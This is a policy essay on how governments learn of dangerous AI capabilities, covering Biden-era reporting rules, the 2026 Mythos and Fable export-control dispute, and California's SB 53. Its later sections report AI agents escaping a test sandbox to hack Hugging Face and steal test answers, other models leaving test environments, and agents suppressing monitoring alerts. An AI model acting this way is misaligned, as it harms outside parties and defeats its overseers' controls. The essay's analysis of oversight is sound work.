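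There may also have been little to report yet. In its September proposal, BIS noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded all or virtually all models then in use. It gave its estimate of zero to 15 companies after collecting answers to the first survey, so it either did not want to reveal the number or still did not know it. If few models had crossed the threshold, many of the early answers may have covered plans and security measures, with few test results to act on.

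### Objections to using a defence law

Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, made the fullest legal case against the duty. Mehra conceded that section 705 is broad, but argued that the president may use it only to carry out the Act's purpose of securing goods and services needed for national defence. AI was not in short supply, and the order's wider aims, which included preventing discrimination, fraud and the displacement of workers, had little to do with defence. Mehra thought the courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a vague statute as giving the executive a power of great economic or political importance. In the same brief, Mehra also criticised Trump's use of the Act to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's use of it to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

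BIS argued in the proposed rule that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for military use. It said the government also had to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons, and that test results would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures. In TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, said BIS was clearly acting within its mandate to collect data on an industry that mattered to defence.

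BIS seems to have the stronger argument on biological and hacking tests. Section 4.2 covers information about weapons, software attacks and the security of the models, and does not mention discrimination or jobs. Section 705 expressly allows studies of industry. Mehra accepted that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries, if the order identified specific threats and tied its demands to defence. No court settled the matter before Trump revoked the order.

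Castro was less convinced by the argument about foreign misuse. Hostile groups can use models from any country, so Castro thought officials would do better to study what those groups can get and which countermeasures would work. This is a fair criticism of relying on American companies' reports alone, but officials can still learn from a report on a leading model which abilities weaker models elsewhere may acquire later.

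Other critics worried about paperwork and trade secrets. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, which it considered an abuse of the Act that would burden developers and endanger their trade secrets. Mehra predicted that the paperwork could delay products and help China catch up. A long delay seems unlikely, given the estimate of 5,000 hours and the fact that the rule did not require companies to wait for approval. The risk to trade secrets was more serious, since a government database of test results and security measures would be an obvious target for spies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked BIS to store the reports securely and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had already promised confidentiality, and asked for advice on storage because it considered the information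 extremely sensitive.

Some groups thought the proposal required too little. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, recommended that companies report more about their red-teaming, so that officials would understand the results more accurately, and that employees have a confidential reporting channel. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended a voluntary channel open to outsiders as well as staff. Either channel would have made it riskier for a company to leave a bad result out of its answers, an omission BIS otherwise had little means of discovering.

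The Act was also less practical as a basis for a permanent duty because Congress has to keep renewing it. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act's authorities lapsed in October and November 2025. A reporting system that relied on section 705 would have lost its legal basis during the lapse even if Trump had kept Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a later extension, but only to September 30, 2026.

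### The revocation in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term, along with other Biden orders. The quarterly reporting system had never taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and BIS never finalized it.

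The revocation left section 705 in place, so a later president could use it again. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to do so in *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), but only for cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. Such a rule would come much closer to what Mehra considered lawful. The administration instead chose voluntary oversight in its own order on advanced AI that year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

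The revocation of Biden's order ended the instruction to collect red-team results, the reports on the security of model weights, the register of large computing clusters and the lower threshold for biology models. A developer that found a dangerous biological capability after January 20, 2025, had no federal duty to report it, though companies could still share their findings with the government's AI testers under voluntary agreements.

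## Claude Mythos and Fable: how the US government responded to capabilities it was told about

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic told US officials that it had built a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, though no federal rule required it to. Over the next three months, officials limited who could use the model, signed testing agreements with three more developers, and forced Anthropic to withdraw a public version, then allowed Anthropic to release it again.

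### The announcement of Mythos in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos could also write code to exploit such flaws and chain several of them to take control of a machine. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their systems before other developers' models caught up.

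Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials before the launch, including staff at CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also reported that the company had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, though it was unclear whether officials would accept. The briefings were voluntary, and Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone. Officials would probably have heard about Mythos soon anyway, because Anthropic had accidentally leaked a draft announcement two weeks earlier.

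Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bailey (2026) argued in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* that such a label makes it hard for a developer to give the government a clear picture of what is coming. Anthropic gave its briefings anyway, but the label was awkward for agencies, many of which reportedly wanted to use Mythos.

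Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration became interested in restricting models like Mythos after large companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. They could do so only because Anthropic had let them use the model. When Anthropic asked to extend access to more operators of critical infrastructure, the White House apparently refused, partly because computing power was scarce. Dean Ball noted in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that the refusal rested on no particular legal authority. Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the result a licensing regime with no basis in law.

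### CAISI's testing agreements in May

On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had reached similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. CAISI tests models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, in classified settings if necessary.

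These tests can reveal a capability that the developer did not look for or mention. But The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* observed that a company that finds a dangerous capability can legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway. CAISI cannot demand information or delay a release, and companies may leave the agreements at any time. NIST's announcement gave no results from the 40 evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them changed a decision.

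CAISI was also short of money and had just lost its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House had pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. In July, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought it needed $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan.

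On the day CAISI announced the agreements, Politico reported that the administration was circulating a draft executive order creating a system to review the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said developers might have to prove their models safe first, as drug makers do. By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea. Trump pulled one version of the order amid concerns that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

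### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which made the reviews voluntary and limited them to hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

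The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered. If it was covered, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. Under the order, these provisions could not be read as authorising a mandatory licence. A separate provision told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate government and company efforts to find and fix software flaws.

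Trump's order gave developers a way to hand over the model itself, rather than requiring reports about it as Biden's had. Direct access partly solves the problem of developers avoiding tests, because officials can run the tests themselves, but only if the developer comes forward.

### Fable's release and the warning from Amazon

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the general public. When the safeguards detect a risky request, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

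Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None had found a method that defeated them across a wide range of tasks, although Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the British institute had made progress towards one. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

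Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a weakness in Fable's safeguards that let them obtain information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government found out almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

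No reporting duty seems to have played a part in this, but Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but not explaining it. Anthropic received a formal directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive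 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required government approval before Anthropic made either model available abroad or to any foreign national.

The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. It was the first known use of US export controls on an AI model already in wide public use. The June 2 order's ban on mandatory licensing did not help Anthropic, because it limited only what officials could do under that part of the order, and the Commerce Department was using export law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it relied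 on were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems.

### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic maintained from the start that the weakness was narrow. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that in its own tests several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Amazon's report described Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents.

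Administration officials insisted that the weakness gave access to dangerous hacking capabilities. Nolan, citing Semafor, reports that they also suspected a group linked to China had already used it. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

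Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public could use Fable again the next day. SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restriction.

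Axios noted that Trump had scrapped the test reports required by Biden's order, but those reports seem unlikely to have prevented the June crisis. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards and had said publicly that users would eventually find ways around them. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a particular weakness was. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that a common standard might have avoided the export controls.

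### Submission 30 days before release

OpenAI went through a similar process with its next model, GPT-5.6. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials barred its public release over fears like those about Mythos, and lifted the restriction at the end of June. OpenAI announced a wide release in early July after negotiating with the government. The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, concluded that the United States was operating essentially a licensing system while denying that it had one, and that officials were apparently making up the rules as they went along.

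The June 2 order required a framework, due on August 1, that was meant to make this more predictable. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. Developers would submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the framework would cover only US developers' leading products, not cheaper AI software.

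Critics replied that nobody approves medicines by secret methods or crash-tests cars in secret. Semafor's columnist was less concerned, arguing that the science of AI safety was too young for any test to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework's real use is to give the government advance notice of new hacking abilities, which it could use for attack and defence and would want to keep private. Some secrecy also has a practical purpose, because a developer that had seen the test questions could train its model to do badly on them.

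These are better reasons for hiding the test questions than for hiding the rules. A developer deciding whether to report something needs to know roughly what will happen if it does. OpenAI and Anthropic may have learned this in private discussions, and the June 2 order allows officials to share their assessments with developers. A smaller company has less information, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat a company they are fighting the same as one they like.

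### Whether Anthropic paid for its candour

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned in June that the export controls could discourage developers from being open with the government. Anthropic had volunteered a lot about Mythos, and it was the first developer to have a model forced off the market. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. In May, Ball had noted that the government was asking Anthropic to limit access to Mythos but had not objected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, although the two models performed similarly in some respects. Ball inferred that officials thought Mythos was better at finding flaws. They may also have worried more about Mythos because Anthropic had told them more about it.

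The Washington Post reported another disclosure that went badly. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos. Anthropic then told them that about 50 more already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Anthropic cut off its access at the government's request. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* took this to mean that Amazon's report was only the last straw, but also noted that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. Even if the Post's account is right, officials were probably angrier about who had access than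 about Anthropic's disclosure.

The timing is the best reason to doubt that the government was punishing disclosure. Anthropic briefed officials in April, and for two months the only known consequence was the limit on access. Officials knew that Fable was coming and let the launch go ahead. They acted within a day of hearing from Amazon and the other companies. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed or paused the model. By that account, the government was reacting to how Anthropic handled someone else's finding.

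Politics may have mattered too. A source suggested to Axios, in remarks picked up by The Decoder, that the escalation had less to do with the security risk than with the government's wider relationship with Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. If the feud was the main cause, a developer on good terms with the White House has less to fear from disclosing what its models can do. But the feud cannot explain everything, because OpenAI also had to negotiate over its next model, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June.

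Executives at another company could reasonably draw two lessons. The first is that silence offers little protection once a model is on sale, because customers, investors and competitors test it and may call the government themselves. The second is that an early warning can make later trouble worse. Anthropic had spent two months explaining how dangerous Mythos was, so when Amazon reported a weakness in the safeguards around the same underlying model, officials already believed those safeguards were preventing something terrible. The same weakness might not have alarmed anyone if nobody had described the model as so dangerous.

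The first lesson does not apply to internal deployment, since Amazon's researchers could test Fable only because Anthropic was selling it. Even then, Bessent received the information on a call that Jassy had scheduled for another purpose.

### Danger as advertising

Critics have often accused AI companies of using warnings about their own products as marketing. Anthropic's April announcement contained a good deal of promotion. It described Mythos as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, showed it beating the company's previous best model, and listed the prices partners would pay once their free credits ran out. Foreign governments and businesses were soon pressing for access. By June Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to sell shares to the public.

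The danger was still real. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed more security bugs in April with Mythos than in the previous 15 months combined, Bailey reports. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that the project was badly needed because freely downloadable models might match Mythos at finding bugs within about six months. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public and giving Fable safeguards so broad that customers complained.

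Since hacking skills attract customers, the Mythos announcement is weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news in general. The publicity may have hurt Anthropic in June. Officials had heard that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, then saw the same underlying model on general sale and heard that a hole in its safeguards was minor. Kahn suggests that a different political communications strategy might have prevented the whole crisis.

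### What developers disclosed afterwards

In the post announcing Fable's return, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised to notify officials of significant ways around those safeguards and of patterns of misuse, and to send them its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It offered staff and computing power for government testing. Some of these promises extended nearly two years of work with the government. Anthropic made them just as officials were letting its best model back on the market, so they are better evidence of what pressure can achieve than of what companies will do voluntarily.

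Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on the standard that had been missing in June. Their draft scores a weakness on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could learn of it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would let developers report minor weaknesses without risking a repeat of June 12, if officials accept it. Anthropic also opened a channel for outside researchers to report weaknesses.

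OpenAI negotiated with officials over GPT-5.6, giving them some say before its wide release. Axios wrote that this would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Altman called the process very productive and told CNBC that developers want to be confident in their safety claims because the world will otherwise become uncomfortable very fast. A company could gain that confidence by testing more thoroughly or by claiming less.

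Evidence that any developer disclosed less is harder to find, and a company that successfully withheld a finding would leave none. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) wrote in July that trust between the government and frontier developers was running low because officials had used their power in ways that seemed punitive and arbitrary. Her judgement, like Murphy's, is about what companies might do. Every documented change has been towards telling officials more, mostly about hacking.

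### Why the attention went to hacking

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable also warned about biological risks. After testing Fable's scientific skills, the company was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Fortune's and Axios's accounts of the calls on June 11 and 12 mention only hacking.

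Part of the reason is that a model's hacking ability is easier to judge than its biological ability. SecureBio writes that cybersecurity experts had spent years watching models pass the milestones that would make them useful to attackers, so they had a fairly clear idea of what a dangerous model would look like.

The companies that a hacking model threatens are also well placed to warn officials about it. Banks, cloud providers and software makers had early access to Mythos, employed people who could test it, and could reach senior officials directly. Hersman notes that government and industry already have ways of sharing information about cyberattacks, but none set up in advance for biological threats from AI. Vaccine makers and hospitals would have to deal with an engineered outbreak, but they do not routinely test new chatbots for their ability to cause one. Outsiders who ran such tests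 on Fable would mostly have received answers from the weaker model.

Officials had their own interest in hacking tools. Ball points out that governments look for software flaws partly to exploit them for espionage, and the NSA was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The US government has renounced biological weapons, so a model that helps with them offers it no comparable benefit.

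The June 2 order built this emphasis into the 30-day framework. A model with ordinary hacking skills and an alarming biological ability would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI's evaluators do check whether models can help with biological weapons, but only in models that developers choose to submit.

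## The Hugging Face breach and the state laws on reporting

On July 16, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic put Fable back on the market, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. By then, the requirement to report serious incidents under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, had been in force for more than six months, but it arguably did not require OpenAI to report this one.

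### How the breach came to light

Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which summarises a lawsuit California later filed. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

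Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Hugging Face also informed the public.

Arnold and Llerena call the breach the first known case of AI systems carrying out a cyberattack on their own before the public could use them. No customer could have tested the unreleased model beforehand. Similar incidents soon emerged at other developers. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Meta also found intrusions by its own systems (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

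### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year count as "large" and have extra duties.

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, lists the dangers that large developers must assess: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out by itself a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or users.

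All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that the law spells out.

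The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require little more in the report than the date and a brief summary.

Developers must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. According to Brookings, a think tank, the report includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, but a clause quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lets the developer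 specify another reasonable schedule.

Finally, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. This makes the company's own safety promises legally binding. The company can also choose how much to promise, because the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

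The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only large developers. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

SB 53 protects California-based employees who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has breached the act, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Employees who are punished for this can sue. Once an employee shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs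 Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for the special protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

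### New York and Illinois

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen call it quite similar to SB 53, except that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to publish more detailed frameworks. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that all three states require the largest developers to publish frameworks and set the revenue threshold at $500 million, and that Illinois added a yearly independent audit. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had included outside audits in its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, but left them out of the later bill.

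The audit could matter for dangerous capabilities, because an auditor who examines a company's testing may find results that the company has told nobody about. New York's shorter deadline matters less. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so New York will get reports of the same few events, only sooner.

Federal policy may displace these laws. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 seeking a uniform national policy on AI, which Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes as a threat to California's SB 53. The law itself lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting standard as sufficient, and developers that follow that standard then need not report to the state, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

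### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The remaining possibility is deception. Arnold and Llerena examine whether the breach meets each condition in the definition, since all of them are required.

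The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception is also hard to define if it depends on what an AI agent intends.

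The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Presumably legislators did not want a report every time a researcher deliberately provokes a model into deceiving its developer. The breach happened during an evaluation, but one meant to measure hacking skills on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they think the breach arguably meets this condition.

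Lastly, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. A model that can break into a company by itself could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in AI models increase the possible damage. A breach with limited costs and no injuries is also far less severe than an event with more than 50 casualties. The state could reply that the breach also showed that OpenAI's containment had failed without the company noticing. That seems a better argument than one based on the agents' skill alone, though a court might still find the link to mass harm too remote.

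Arnold and Llerena therefore conclude that the duty was unclear, not that OpenAI was exempt. Later disclosures have made deception easier to allege. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This fits the deception category better than the breach does, because the agents interfered with monitoring, apparently outside any test designed to make them do so. To qualify, the interference would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

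Under this definition, a developer must report an event only if it involved deception and showed increased risk, but it may take an investigation to establish either. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information. In the meantime, the developer decides how to read the ambiguous conditions, and a company that would rather not report has a respectable legal argument for not doing so.

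The deadline is also uncertain because SB 53 does not define "discover", as Mondaq notes. The attorney general alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. If the 15 days start only when a company understands what such signs mean, a company with poor monitoring has longer to report.

Even a timely report might not have told officials much, because a date and a brief summary need not answer any of the questions outsiders needed answered in July. Arnold and Llerena list these questions: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, how quickly it warned those affected, and whether anything similar had happened before.

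They would require a report when an event is likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. Such events would include anything unexpected, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. A developer busy containing a problem could send a simple notice first and a full account later. State agencies would get the power to investigate and write detailed rules. Those rules would be essential because a company can't easily predict what will surprise an official, and a trigger based on surprise could be as easy to dispute as one based on deception.

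Arnold and Llerena also want states to pass what they learn to the federal government, which leads on national security. They point out that some of the state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies report about internal use.

OpenAI also asked for a stronger SB 53 after the breach, and in November a panel that Newsom convened recommended wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

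### When a test reveals a danger and nothing has gone wrong

Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives novices substantial help with growing a dangerous virus. Nobody has misused the model, stolen its weights or been hurt, and the model answered the testers' questions openly. The finding is not a critical safety incident in California, and it will not be one in New York or Illinois, which use the same definition. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

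The table shows what SB 53 requires in this case and in several others.

| Event | What the developer must provide | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon | Nothing | None | None |
| A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model | A summary of the assessment | Cal OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
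| A large developer releases the model | A transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk | The public | Before release |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls, and the law's other conditions are met | An incident report | Cal OES | 15 days |
| The developer loses control of the model and someone is injured | An incident report | Cal OES | 15 days |
| A critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A disclosure | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

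The transparency report is the most likely way for the virus result to come out. If the developer finds the ability in February and releases the model in June, officials may first learn of it in June, when the public does. The report might also reveal little, since the developer could write that it assessed biological risks and added safeguards without disclosing how much help the model gave before the safeguards were added. There are good reasons not to publish those details, but SB 53 has no confidential version of the release report for officials. A developer below the revenue threshold does not have to summarise its risk assessment.

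If the company decides not to release the model, it does not have to produce a transparency report. Withholding the model may well be the responsible decision, but officials then get no warning that a less cautious developer may soon build a similar one.

The quarterly summaries have the advantage of reaching Cal OES in confidence before release, but they cover only catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". A model that helps novices grow viruses is dangerous mainly because members of the public could use it, and they can't while only staff have access. A cautious company might report the result anyway, since an employee could misuse the model or a thief could take the weights. Another could reasonably conclude that the result has nothing to do with internal use. The summaries seem better suited to risks such as a model escaping its developer's control.

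SB 53 also does not specify which biological tests a developer must run. A large developer that promises particular tests in its framework must run them or risk a fine. It has far more freedom if it promises only to assess biological risk appropriately, and the law gives it little reason to be more specific.

An employee who wanted to warn the state about the virus result would need to be on the staff responsible for risk and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger. The employee might doubt this while the model was still locked away. Colleagues in other jobs would have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which would not help much because keeping the result secret would not be illegal.

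### What the state has learned so far

According to Mondaq, Cal OES had not released its official reporting system as of February 2026, although its website gave contact details for reports. The agency now has an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. The agency must write an anonymised summary of the incidents for the governor and legislature each year, but the law has not yet been in force for a full year, so outsiders can't tell how many reports have arrived or whether OpenAI sent one about Hugging Face.

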